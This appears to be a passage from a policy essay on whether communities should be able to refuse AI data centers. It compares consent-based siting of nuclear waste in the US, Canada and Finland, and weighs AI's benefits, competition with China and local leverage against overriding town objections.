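The town could protect itself by comparing its offer with what others got. Columbia Law School reports that Byron, New York, with fewer than 3,000 people, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years for hosting a 280 MW solar farm. That is about $4,500 a year per megawatt. Data centers and solar farms do different kinds of harm, but a poor town could at least start from such a figure. It cannot make the same calculation from Lancaster's agreement, which omits how much power the data centers will use. Brookings found that the public cannot see the energy and water terms of some other data center contracts at all.

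## Letting communities volunteer, as in nuclear waste siting

A town ends up with three weeks and no lawyer because the developer picked both the town and the deadline. In consent-based siting, communities volunteer first, and whoever needs a site chooses only among them. A community may withdraw until a set point. Several governments have used versions of this method to find sites for spent nuclear reactor fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

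### How the process works

The sponsor begins with an open call that describes the facility, the safety requirements and what the host would get. A community that answers commits only to learning more. The sponsor then pays for the community to hire its own engineers and lawyers, because a town of 1,000 people could not afford them and would otherwise have to trust the sponsor's experts.

The studies come next. For nuclear waste, they involve years of drilling, as well as research on jobs, housing and roads. The sponsor drops any place with unsuitable rock, even if residents want the project. The community can also withdraw during this period. That right makes the earlier steps safer for a town, because it can ask questions without anyone treating that as agreement.

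Communities that remain in the process hold a formal test of willingness, such as a referendum, and sign a binding agreement on money, limits and oversight. They may sign the agreement first, with a yes vote required for it to take effect, so that residents know the terms when they vote. A regulator must still license the facility.

### Yucca Mountain

The United States first tried to choose a site without asking for volunteers. In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to compare several possible repositories and to start taking utilities' waste by 1998. In 1987, with costs rising, Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge in Nevada about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The state had no nuclear power plants and few votes in Congress.

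The 1982 law gave the chosen state a veto, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could override it. Nevada Governor Kenny Guinn used the veto in April 2002, two months after President George W. Bush approved the site. The House overrode him by 306 to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39. Nevada kept fighting in court and in Congress, where its senator Harry Reid became majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the license application in 2010, and Congress soon stopped funding the project. Patteson (2026), in *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*, describes the site as uncompleted and abandoned.

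The waste is still where the utilities left it. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) lists 80 storage sites, 26 of them without a working reactor, and reports that the government has paid $12.2 billion in court judgments. In 2012, a federal commission recommended that the country switch to consent-based siting.

Yucca Mountain is weak evidence that imposing data centers on communities would fail, although supporters of voluntary siting often cite it as proof that imposing a facility does not work. Nevada had more than twenty years to find allies against the project before its funding ended, whereas a developer may finish a data center before the next election. The case against imposing data centers therefore has to rest more on fairness than on the likelihood of failure.

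### Canada's fourteen-year search

A 2002 Canadian law led to the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a nonprofit funded by the waste producers. When the NWMO called for volunteers in 2010, it promised to build the repository only at a safe site with "informed and willing" hosts, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada selects location for used nuclear fuel repository*. Twenty-two communities expressed interest.

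The NWMO itself ruled out many of them. In 2015, for example, it dropped Creighton, Saskatchewan, and Schreiber, Ontario, because their geology was too complex. By 2019 two areas remained, both in Ontario, and each paired a municipality with a First Nation. The township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation were in the northwest, and South Bruce and Saugeen Ojibway Nation were in the southern farm country.

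Ignace signed a conditional agreement in March 2024 worth about C$170 million over 80 years, or roughly C$1,800 a year for each of its 1,200 residents. The next month it polled residents, and about 77% of the 640 who took part were in favor. The council voted yes in July. South Bruce voted yes in an October referendum, 1,604 to 1,526. APTN News' *Northern Ontario site selected for nuclear waste underground repository* reports that Saugeen Ojibway Nation had not decided by then, although the NWMO planned to choose a site by the end of the year.

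Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation made its own decision, and Ignace's approval could not substitute for it. This gave the Nation more power than Canada's legal duty to consult usually does. On November 18, the Nation agreed to move to the next phase (NWMO, 2024). The agreement did not cover construction, and the Nation intends to carry out its own regulatory review. Ten days later, the NWMO selected the Ignace area for the repository, reportedly a $26 billion project (CKPG Today, *Northern Ontario site selected for nuclear waste underground repository*, 2024).

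Even this careful process left out people with a claim to be part of the community. The site is about 40 kilometers west of Ignace, outside the township. The settlements of Dyment and Borups Corners are closer, but they have no municipal government that could volunteer or refuse. Eagle Lake First Nation went to court in December 2024, arguing that the NWMO should have recognized it as a host too.

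Communities along the transport route had no vote either. Most of the waste is in southern Ontario, so it would travel more than 1,000 kilometers by road or rail. Nishnawbe Aski Nation, which represents 49 First Nations in northern Ontario, has opposed the plan, partly because an accident could contaminate land and water along the route. These communities bear some of the risk but get little of the money. Still, giving each of them a veto would probably stop any project. If 50 communities were each 95% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 would agree is about 8%. Strict shipping rules and money for local fire crews would protect them without blocking the repository.

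Finland relied more on a firm local veto than on volunteers. The waste company Posiva chose which places to study, but under a 1987 law the government could not approve a repository unless the host municipality agreed. Eurajoki, which already had nuclear reactors, voted 20 to 7 in favor in 2000. Finland has since come closest to opening a repository, though Larson notes that no country yet has a permanent one for this waste. Finland's experience suggests that a veto matters more than who makes the first approach, and that willing hosts are easier to find where people already know the industry.

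### American governors volunteer their states

In the early 2020s, the US government began seeking communities willing to store nuclear waste temporarily. As part of this search, a group of local governments in Colorado accepted tens of thousands of federal dollars to learn how city and county officials felt about hosting it, according to KUNC's *Many states have resisted nuclear waste storage plans* (2025). The group began quietly, and KUNC's *Mistrust bubbles up as nuclear waste storage talks come to rural Colorado* (2025) describes the suspicion that followed.

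In 2026 the Trump administration offered states a larger package, the Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus. A state that agrees to take spent fuel gets federal help to attract fuel factories, reactors and perhaps data centers. The U.S. Department of Energy received 28 applications from 26 states and promises nearly 25,000 jobs from a campus (*Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced*, 2026). In July it signed agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho. The agreements are not binding (WGAU, *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help*, 2026). On December 3, Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026) reported that the three states would start drafting host agreements.

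The department's timetable is much faster than Canada's. The department wanted the first facilities running around 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Five potential states selected to host US nuclear innovation campuses*. The volunteers so far are mostly governors. Pam Kingfisher, a Cherokee activist in Oklahoma, objects in *Catching the Nuclear Waste Hot Potato* (2026) that her governor volunteered the whole state and that she learned of it from the news.

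West Virginia joined the finalists in September and withdrew the same month. *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that the governor's energy office had offered four sites, including a flooded quarry near Harpers Ferry, without consulting residents or local officials. "I thought it was a joke," said Pasha Majdi, president of the county commission. A newspaper obtained the proposal through a public records request. Governor Patrick Morrisey called the newspaper's report fake news, and the state withdrew days later.

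The right to withdraw protected Jefferson County, where the quarry is, but only because the governor chose to use it. A spokesman for the Energy Department credited the program's success to letting "states and local communities decide for themselves". The department could make that true by considering only sites whose counties have also applied.

Local people sometimes start a bid themselves, though not always from a strong position. In 1988 a newspaper publisher led a campaign to bring nuclear waste to southern West Virginia because the coal industry was leaving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Devastated Area May Place Its Hopes in Nuclear Waste Storage*. An open call gives such a place time and advice, but doesn't provide another employer.

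### What would work for data centers

Spent nuclear fuel already exists, so if every community refuses it, it has to stay at the 80 places that store it now. A data center that no community volunteers to host doesn't have to be built. The developer can offer more money, make the building quieter, or decide that the project isn't worth the price.

Spent fuel can also wait in steel and concrete casks for decades, at some cost, but a data center developer that waited fourteen years for a site would miss several generations of chips. Canada needed only one repository, and nobody could repeat its search for each of the more than 2,700 data center projects that Hsu and Susskind counted.

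But a community could go through the process once, before any developer appears. Suppose a state gives a county $500,000 to hire engineers and a lawyer, who spend a year studying its water, grid capacity and quietest neighborhoods. Residents then vote on whether to accept up to 250 MW of data centers under a fixed noise limit, a water cap and a minimum payment. If they vote yes, the state lists the county as open, and a developer that meets the terms gets a permit within three months. The county can leave the list until a developer files an application. The hypothetical 250 MW campus pays $25 million a year in property tax, so its taxes would cover the $500,000 in about a week.

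Developers would have a reason to use the list, since most of the delay would be over before they arrived and residents would be less likely to sue. They would still need power, so a willing county without spare grid capacity would be of little use to them. Residents would be approving a type of project without knowing which company would run it, so their consent would be less specific than consent to a single proposal. Strict limits would only partly solve this problem.

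The hardest feature to copy is the NWMO's promise not to build without a willing host. The NWMO was the only organization looking for a site, so its own promise was enough to protect unwilling communities. Data center developers compete with each other, and one that finds the terms too strict can go to a county that never volunteered but where old industrial zoning allows the project by right. A state could prevent this by allowing large data centers only in places that had opted in, but it would have to turn away projects if too few places did.

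### Britain's AI Growth Zones and Georgia's "ready" communities

Britain has asked local and regional authorities to bid for data centers. In February 2025 it invited them to put their communities forward as AI Growth Zones, which get faster planning and help with power connections, according to Morby's *Government opens bidding for new AI Growth Zones* (2025). Think Digital Partners' *Government kickstarts next phase of AI Growth Zones* (2025) reported more than 200 early responses. "We have the land, we have the power," said a regional leader from Teesside, a former steelmaking area, in the UK government's announcement.

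The UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) requires a site to have at least 500 MW of power by 2030 and 100 acres of land. Applicants must also send letters of support from local authorities and evidence that they have talked to "local stakeholders". The examples given are business partnerships and development corporations. Developers can also apply, and the rules do not require a poll or vote of residents.

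Letters from elected councils have some value, as they did in Jay, Maine. But applicants must also show they are willing to meet "ambitious delivery timelines", and a council that has promised to help may later have to judge the planning application. *Powering AI Growth*, an article by the law firm CMS, discusses approving projects automatically inside the zones. If the government did that, the choice of zone could become the last real local decision, and residents would have had no formal part in it.

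The Georgia Chamber of Commerce launched its Data Center Ready Community Designation in May 2026. County commissions can opt in, and so can development authorities, whose members are usually appointed. The chamber checks a place's infrastructure, workforce and zoning, according to WGAU's *New Georgia program aims to bring more data centers to local communities*. This usefully prompts officials to think about zoning before a developer arrives. But the advice comes from an organization that promotes data centers, and a county that opts in has no other adviser unless it pays for one.

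By August the chamber had not disclosed any early participants, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Chamber is looking for communities that really want data centers* (2026). A resident might therefore not know that their county had volunteered. In the newspaper's April poll, majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters disapproved of data centers in their communities. People outside a volunteering county also have a stake, because Georgia expects to lose $2.5 billion in tax revenue to data center incentives in fiscal 2026, according to GlobeSt (2026).

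DeKalb County, near Atlanta, came closer to the learning stage of the Canadian process without joining any scheme. Route Fifty's *Data center ‘gold rush’ pits local officials’ hunt for new revenue* (2026) describes how the county stopped taking data center applications and held packed town halls on the possible benefits and harms. While the county could still say no, residents heard its chief executive, Lorraine Cochran-Johnson, argue at one town hall that the tax revenue could matter more than the 30 to 70 jobs.

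## Whether AI's benefits justify overriding local objections

Cochran-Johnson argued that data centers could be good for DeKalb County itself. Reason reports that President Trump made a similar argument more bluntly in August 2026, writing that communities that reject data centers will "end up being backwards and poor". If that is true, a town that refuses a data center has misjudged its own interests, and the remedy is to persuade it. But some people think a town should have to accept a data center even if the town ends up worse off, because everyone else gains so much. Without this stronger claim, it is hard to defend letting a higher authority override a town's refusal.

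Supporters of data centers seldom set out the whole argument. Scott Segal, of the law firm Bracewell, told Bloomberg Law that the country would never end up deciding not to build them, because "It's too important", according to Bracewell (2026). A post by another law firm, Holland & Hart's *The World Needs More Data Centers, Not Fewer*, calls the opposition's view of data centers "dangerous" because AI will make urgent breakthroughs possible. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

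1. AI brings very large benefits to people in general.
2. Those benefits depend on building many more data centers soon.
3. Local refusals prevent that construction or seriously delay it.
4. The benefits lost this way outweigh the harm to people who live near the sites.
5. Nothing less intrusive than an override would secure the benefits.

Someone can believe AI will do enormous good and still reject the conclusion, because all five premises have to be true of the particular data center a town refused.

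### What AI had achieved by late 2026

Some of the best evidence of AI's benefits comes from medicine. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a randomized trial of breast cancer screening among about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Interim results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

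AI has also solved major problems in mathematics. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The same month, OpenAI released an AI solution to a major open problem in linear programming, the mathematics that airlines and factories use to plan schedules. Neither result has changed most people's lives yet, but both are strong evidence that AI can do original research, and most of the larger benefits supporters expect would come from research.

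Economists have found smaller effects than these achievements might suggest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. AI has since become far more capable, so his estimate is probably too low.

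Even 0.66% of a $30 trillion economy is about $200 billion a year. The United States has 4,000 or more data centers, according to Fortune (2026). If 4,000 data centers each did $1.5 million of harm a year to their neighbors, as the hypothetical 250 MW campus does, the total would be $6 billion a year. Leaving electricity bills aside, even a skeptic about AI's economic effects should accept that its total benefits are much larger than the harm to data centers' neighbors.

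### How much depends on new data centers

The Swedish trial is weak evidence that a construction boom is justified. Software that reads mammograms needs far less computing power than a large chatbot, so hospitals could use it everywhere even if nobody built another large data center. The mathematical proofs are better evidence, because they came from large models that AI companies train and run on many thousands of chips. But those chips were already running in existing data centers, so the proofs are less helpful to a town deciding whether to accept a new one.

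Another data center would be useful. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*).

Companies can also get more out of their existing data centers by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per watt, writing more efficient software, or training models when fewer customers are online. The energy analyst Amory Lovins argued in May 2025 that AI's technical efficiency was quadrupling roughly every year and that the rush to build could waste at least $100 billion. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the US coal industry claimed information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. In 2024, data centers used less than 5% of US electricity.

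That is a good reason to distrust forecasts, but efficiency doesn't remove the need to build. It makes AI cheaper, so people use more of it, and total electricity demand can still rise, as it has so far.

When computing power is scarce, its price rises, and the customers who get the least from it tend to stop buying first. Refusing a data center is therefore more likely to prevent some automated advertising than a cancer diagnosis. This is only a tendency, because an advertiser can sometimes outbid a university laboratory.

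### Whether refusals stop projects or move them

Counts of canceled projects overstate how much capacity local opposition removes, because a project that one town rejects can reappear in another. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the research service Heatmap Pro counted at least 25 projects that local opposition ended in 2025, with a combined demand of 4.7 gigawatts. Fortune (2026) reports more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. Neither figure shows how many of the developers built elsewhere.

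The best evidence on that point comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction through permits and satellite images and sells its forecasts to investors and technology companies. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that developers who expect to lose a vote often withdraw before it, then move to a friendlier place, submit a new design, or look for land that needs fewer approvals. Large companies keep several sites in reserve for this. During six months of growing opposition, the firm changed by only about 1% its forecast of what the largest technology companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026, and changed its forecast for leased data centers by less than 5%.

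In *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, Davis and Olson (2026) found a similar pattern in October. By then there were more than 300 local moratoria, yet SemiAnalysis expected the industry to add over 50 GW in the United States in 2027, and construction on nearly half of that was well advanced. New York's statewide pause had delayed nearly 1 GW. These figures predate the November elections, in which voters almost everywhere chose tighter limits, so they may understate the effect of opposition in 2028 and later.

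Apex, North Carolina, received a real proposal the size of the hypothetical campus. Oladimeji (2026), in *Developer Withdraws Proposal for 250MW Data Center in Apex, North Carolina*, reports that Natelli Investments wanted to build 250 MW of data centers on 89 acres next to a nuclear plant and said the project would bring governments $20.7 million in tax revenue. The company withdrew in March 2026 after strong opposition, but Bae (2026), in *Data center developer pulls back from Apex for now*, reports that it might return if the town's zoning allows data centers. A tracker would reasonably count Apex as a cancellation, although the capacity may still be built there or elsewhere.

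Opposition seriously delays some large projects. Oracle told investors in June to expect its $165 billion Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico to open in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect it to have power until 2029. Opponents slowed every step, and state regulators cited about 7,155 public comments when they postponed their decision on the air permits.

However, the project had other problems that overriding a county board would not have solved. The applicant had proposed two gas plants that would each emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules, but regulators calculated that one of them could emit 521 tons. A state agency also refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land.

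### What one refusal costs

Suppose a county refuses the hypothetical 250 MW campus, and the developer builds it in another county a year later. At full load, the campus would use 250 MW × 8,760 hours, or about 2.2 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the refusal removes about 0.45% of that amount for one year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts AI data centers' total power capacity at about 30 GW in late 2025, so the campus would be about 0.8% of that capacity.

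The loss can also be expressed in time. If efficiency quadruples every year, as Lovins estimates, and existing data centers get the full benefit, they gain as much useful computing in about two days as the campus would add. If efficiency only doubles every year, the same gain takes about four days.

A supporter of the campus could reply that even a two-day delay matters when the stakes are high enough. If AI leads to treatments that save a million lives a year, getting them two days later would mean about 5,500 more deaths, which is far worse than anything the campus would do to its neighbors.

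But new treatments also need laboratory work, clinical trials and regulatory approval, which take years and don't speed up in proportion to computing power. The lost capacity would probably come from uses less valuable than medical research. And if a two-day delay made a town responsible for thousands of deaths, an AI company that used 250 MW to make funny videos would be just as responsible.

A refusal can still cost more money than it saves. Suppose the campus gives its owners and users $100 million a year more than it costs to build and run. This figure is invented, and the real one could be much higher. If moving the campus delays its start by a year but it still operates for twenty years, the delay costs about $59 million at a 5% discount rate. The harm to the 300 neighbors comes to about $19 million over the same period. The refusal saves about $17 million of that if the new site has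 30 neighbors, since they would be harmed too. The country doesn't lose the property tax, because the new county collects it.

By a cost-benefit test, the first county should have accepted. But $59 million would also pay each of the 300 neighbors almost $200,000, about three times their losses. The more a year's delay costs, the more the developer can afford to offer residents to avoid it.

### If every town refused

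The loss is much greater if the campus cannot be built elsewhere. The 50 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add in 2027 equals 200 campuses of 250 MW. At full load, they would use 438 terawatt-hours a year, about nine-tenths of what all the world's data centers used in 2025. The loss would also grow faster than the number of refusals, because the first few refusals would mostly displace the least valuable uses of AI, while later ones would displace research and medicine too.

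Delays would lengthen in a similar way. If each town has a probability *p* of refusing, independently of the others, a developer that tries one town at a time will face an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) refusals before a town accepts. That is one refusal if *p* is 50%, four if 80%, and nineteen if 95%. If each refusal took a year, few developers would wait nineteen years. They can shorten the search by approaching several towns at once. For example, The Business Journal reports that Pekin, Illinois, turned down a developer linked to a similar proposal in Lordstown, Ohio.

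A town can't fully defend its refusal by pointing out that one campus provides less than 1% of the world's data center capacity, because every other town could say the same. If residents think the country needs more data centers, they should accept that some town has to host them and that it might be theirs.

But that doesn't entitle a government to override the first town that refuses. It can wait for evidence of a national shortage of sites, such as a rising share of refused projects that never find another site. As long as the industry keeps adding capacity at the pace SemiAnalysis reports, that evidence is missing. Waiting is also risky, because a data center takes years to plan and build, and officials might notice the shortage late.

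### Many small gains against a few large losses

Suppose a billion people each gain ten cents a year from the campus. Their total gain is $100 million, about 67 times the neighbors' combined loss. But nobody would notice the ten cents, while each neighbor loses the equivalent of $5,000.

Scanlon gave a famous example of this problem in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. Scanlon argued that they should do it immediately, however many millions of people are watching.

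A neighbor who sleeps badly is much better off than Jones, though, and some people who benefit from AI have more at stake than a soccer match. A woman whose cancer would otherwise go unnoticed has a stronger claim than someone who can hear fans at night. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposed in 2014 adding up many people's claims only if each is serious enough to compare with the strongest claim on the other side. By that rule, no number of ten-cent gains could outweigh the neighbors' sleep, but enough saved lives could. Anyone defending an override on these grounds has to show that this campus would help save lives. Breast cancer screening is a poor example because it can expand without the campus.

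It also matters who gets the gains. In a 2004 paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. If AI follows this pattern, overriding local objections would mainly benefit the public, not a technology company's shareholders. But AI may not follow it, since a few companies control the best models and AI could lower the wages of the people whose work it does. Either way, the neighbors have a claim to compensation, which companies can afford to pay if they keep most of the gains, and taxpayers can if the public gets them.

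The Washington Examiner's *The data center doomers must be defeated* points out that the opponents of railroads, electricity and highways all lost, and argues that the United States became the leading economic and military power as a result. The country gained a great deal from its highways, but planners ran some of them through Black neighborhoods such as Rondo in St. Paul and Overtown in Miami, where many residents lost homes and businesses so that other people could drive faster. Protesters in San Francisco and lower Manhattan stopped some urban freeways, and the national network worked without them. In 1970 Congress required federal projects to help pay the moving costs of the people they displaced, and highway construction continued.

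### Whether anything less than an override would work

Some opponents of moratoria don't want to override individual towns. Robert Mayo, a researcher at North Dakota State University, argues in the Washington Examiner (*Data center bans don't protect communities. They paralyze them*, 2026) that a blanket ban stops good projects along with bad ones. He contrasts two data centers in North Dakota. One developer built 800 feet from homes, ignored residents and overwhelmed the local grid, and the county commission voted to cut the data center's power. The other chose a remote site and held public meetings before building. Mayo praises South Dakota, which rejected a moratorium but lets local governments block projects.

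In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, Depp (2026) makes a free-market case against moratoria, warning that a data center that a government prohibits "simply goes elsewhere" and takes its investment and tax revenue with it. This is a good reason for a town to think carefully before refusing. But it also undermines the case for overriding a town's refusal, because AI users still get most of the benefit if the data center goes elsewhere in the country.

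Depp recommends special rate plans like AEP Ohio's, which protect other customers from the costs of serving data centers. He reports that utilities created at least 38 such plans between 2018 and early 2026, 30 of them in the last two years of that period. These plans address one common objection to data centers without taking any authority away from towns.

AI's benefits don't help the neighbor who hears a data center's fans. The developer could install quieter equipment, build farther from her house, offer a payment she is willing to accept, or look for a community that has volunteered to host the data center. Overriding her objections is hard to justify until the developer has tried these alternatives.

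A supporter of overrides can answer that the alternatives take time and sometimes fail. The Virginia survey suggests that some residents would refuse almost any payment. Some sites are also hard to replace. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a new grid connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, so land beside a power plant, like the site in Apex, may be unusually valuable. If one site could supply power years before any other, and the town refused every reasonable offer, an override would be much easier to defend than for a project with many possible locations. Even then, the government should hold the developer to the noise limits and payments in its best offer, so that residents still receive them after being overruled.

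### The argument from competition with China

The national security argument depends less on AI's benefits to ordinary users. Supporters say the United States must stay ahead of China because a country with better AI could gain a military and economic advantage, and that every delay in building data centers helps China catch up. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." Abernathy (2026) argues in *Data center opposition needs to give way to realities of the world* that the country has a national security interest in being "the world's pacemaker". The Washington Examiner's *War on data centers a front in vital fight for AI* accepts that some objections have merit and that companies must work closely with communities, but insists that the United States cannot cede the field to China.

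This version has one clear advantage, which is that national defense protects the host town too, so its residents benefit whether or not they use AI. Democracies also sometimes impose unequal burdens for defense, such as taking land for military bases. If losing the lead to China would put the whole country in danger, keeping it would matter far more than a few hundred people's sleep. But this justifies overriding a town's refusal only if the refusal would make that loss noticeably more likely.

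The American lead over China in AI is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared models on a common index and found that on December 3, 2026, China's best open-weight model, which anyone can download, matched a score that a public American model had reached 93 days earlier. American companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

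If every American project started a year late and China's did not, a lead of a few months could disappear. That is a serious argument against a nationwide halt to construction, such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, but a weak argument against one county's veto. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China. If American sites account for three-quarters of the 30 GW that Epoch AI counted, the 250 MW campus is about 1% of the American total. Losing it for a year would then reduce the American advantage from 5 times to about 4.9 times.

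America's lead over China doesn't grow in proportion to its computing power, either. The AI Futures Project expects China to stay only three to six months behind despite the fivefold difference, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's real advantage is having enough total computing power to deploy AI widely and try more approaches. On that view, capacity matters even if Chinese models are nearly as good, but a campus that moves to another county still adds to the national total.

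### Chips and power

Chinese companies are short of chips. US export controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for China to mass-produce them, and Epoch AI reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on chips from the American company Nvidia. The AI Futures Project estimates that computing costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. Kyle Chan told a House committee that limited access to chips and capital holds Chinese labs back. The federal government can protect the US lead in AI through export policy without overriding any American town's objections.

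China has an important advantage in electricity, which is the best evidence for the security argument. The technology analyst Rui Ma writes that China has added at least twenty times the power its AI sector should need over the next five years, while the United States will have to add power much faster than it has been. If Chinese companies get enough chips, they could put them to use quickly while American developers wait for grid connections.

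Some researchers doubt that power limits the United States this severely, for example in a December 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Even if it does, overriding a zoning vote won't build a power plant. Depp makes the same complaint about moratoria, which suppress demand without adding supply. An override helps only if the refused site had power that no willing site could match.

China's experience also suggests that building quickly can be wasteful. In *Democracy vs. data centers*, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains that local governments in China subsidized data centers in western provinces, where land and energy are cheap, and that many now run well below capacity. She argues that local opposition forces American developers to explain who will use a data center and what happens if it fails. She concedes that opposition could go too far and leave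 the United States without the computing power it needs to compete.

The United States has many weak proposals that such questions might weed out. Depp reports that Texas had about 1,800 proposed projects waiting for grid connections, with a combined demand of 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak. Only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans. The country loses nothing when a town refuses a project that was never likely to open, although a town board may not be able to tell which projects those are.

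### Where the data center goes instead

Mayo warns that each month of delay pushes investment toward China, Europe and the Middle East. These destinations have very different implications for security. An American company refused permission in Ohio is unlikely to build in China instead, because export controls restrict the advanced chips it could install there. A refusal helps China mainly by slowing the United States, and if the company moves to another state, that slowdown lasts only as long as the move takes.

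A data center in Europe would most likely be in an allied country, though under foreign law. The Gulf states are a harder case because the United States would have less control over who uses the computers and how well they are guarded. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and warns that political opposition at home is growing while Gulf states offer developers energy and money. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, however, refused projects usually move to a friendlier local jurisdiction. The security argument would be much stronger if most of them were leaving the country.

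The argument also depends on what the computers will do. A campus that runs intelligence work for the military has a better claim to special treatment than one that mostly sells chatbot subscriptions, even if the subscriptions help pay for research that later has military uses. Federal lawyers have called xAI's data center near Memphis critical to military efforts. That may be a good reason to keep its computers running, but it isn't a reason to run its turbines without the usual pollution controls, unless the military could not have waited for xAI to install them.

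## Refusing data centers in order to slow or steer AI

If the work a data center does can justify overriding a town's objections, that work might also be a reason for the town to refuse it. Some opponents would object to an AI company's data center even if it were silent and lowered their electricity bills, because they fear that AI will take their jobs, give a few companies too much power or escape human control. Gurley (2025), in *Demands for Data Center Moratoriums Surge*, reports that more than 230 organizations signed a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium on data centers. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch organized the letter, which described generative AI and cryptocurrency as threats to a whole generation. A county zoning board is an odd place to raise such broad fears, since it normally deals with setbacks and noise studies.

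### How much of the opposition is about AI

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centers a proxy for AI because they are the part people can see. It cites the Vox headline "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." Senator Bernie Sanders drew a similar conclusion from the November ballot measures, calling the results "an unmistakable message" in a December speech urging Congress to restrict AI, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Giella also cites a Politico poll in which about two out of three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

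But people can fear AI and still oppose a data center for some other reason. Tran considers the cost of electricity the most pressing concern and treats worries about AI as background. Opponents in Gallup's survey also named water and power more often than AI. The best evidence that views of AI do drive opposition is the University of Virginia experiment in which people seemed to judge data centers by their opinion of the AI industry.

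Both findings could be right, because someone who distrusts AI companies will more readily believe the worst about their water use. The reporter quoted in *No data centers in my backyard* kept hearing "I don't believe them" from residents in response to promises about cooling systems, taxes and jobs. A complaint about water may therefore be partly a complaint about the company. An experiment could separate the two by describing the same building to everyone and changing only the tenant. Attitudes to AI probably explain some of the opposition, but nobody can say how much until someone runs that experiment.

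Sanders's reading of the ballot results is therefore doubtful. Voters were deciding on megawatt limits, rezonings and moratoria. Someone who voted for Trenton's 25 MW limit may want AI companies to move faster, as long as they build elsewhere.

### The case for using the leverage

The strongest reason to refuse is that AI companies expose everyone to risks that nobody agreed to bear. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Even if the chance were only 2%, a fifth of his lower figure, each person's risk would equal the 1-in-50 chance of death that the hypothetical street plant imposed on its neighbors over twenty years. Hansson would permit such a risk only within a fair system that works to the advantage of the people exposed, and many people doubt that AI will benefit them.

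IHRB sees two failures of legitimacy: host communities have little influence over nearby data centers, and the public has little influence over the few companies that control the most powerful AI. Zhang argues that Americans have had almost no say in how companies train AI or which products they release, so challenging a data center is one of the few forms of leverage they have.

Holmes makes this argument from history. States that needed ordinary men for their armies had to give them some say in government, and rich city dwellers paid for sewers because they could catch diseases from the poor. In each case, Holmes argues, people had power because someone needed what they could withhold. He values local permission highly for this reason, but he wants people to use it to bargain for a public share of the wealth AI produces, not to stop AI. He warns that they will lose this leverage if governments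 stop requiring local permission.

Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presents the teenagers who crowded a zoning meeting in DeKalb County and the conservative farmers who fought a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, as the start of a working-class movement against Big Tech.

People have some other ways to slow or steer AI, though they are limited. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and Brookings reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, started with $140 million to spend on friendly candidates. But voters have just given Democrats control of both chambers, and states can also regulate AI, as California did in 2025 when it required the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Legislation is slow, and a resident who wants to stop AI this year may find a zoning hearing more satisfying, but legislation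 can regulate AI directly.

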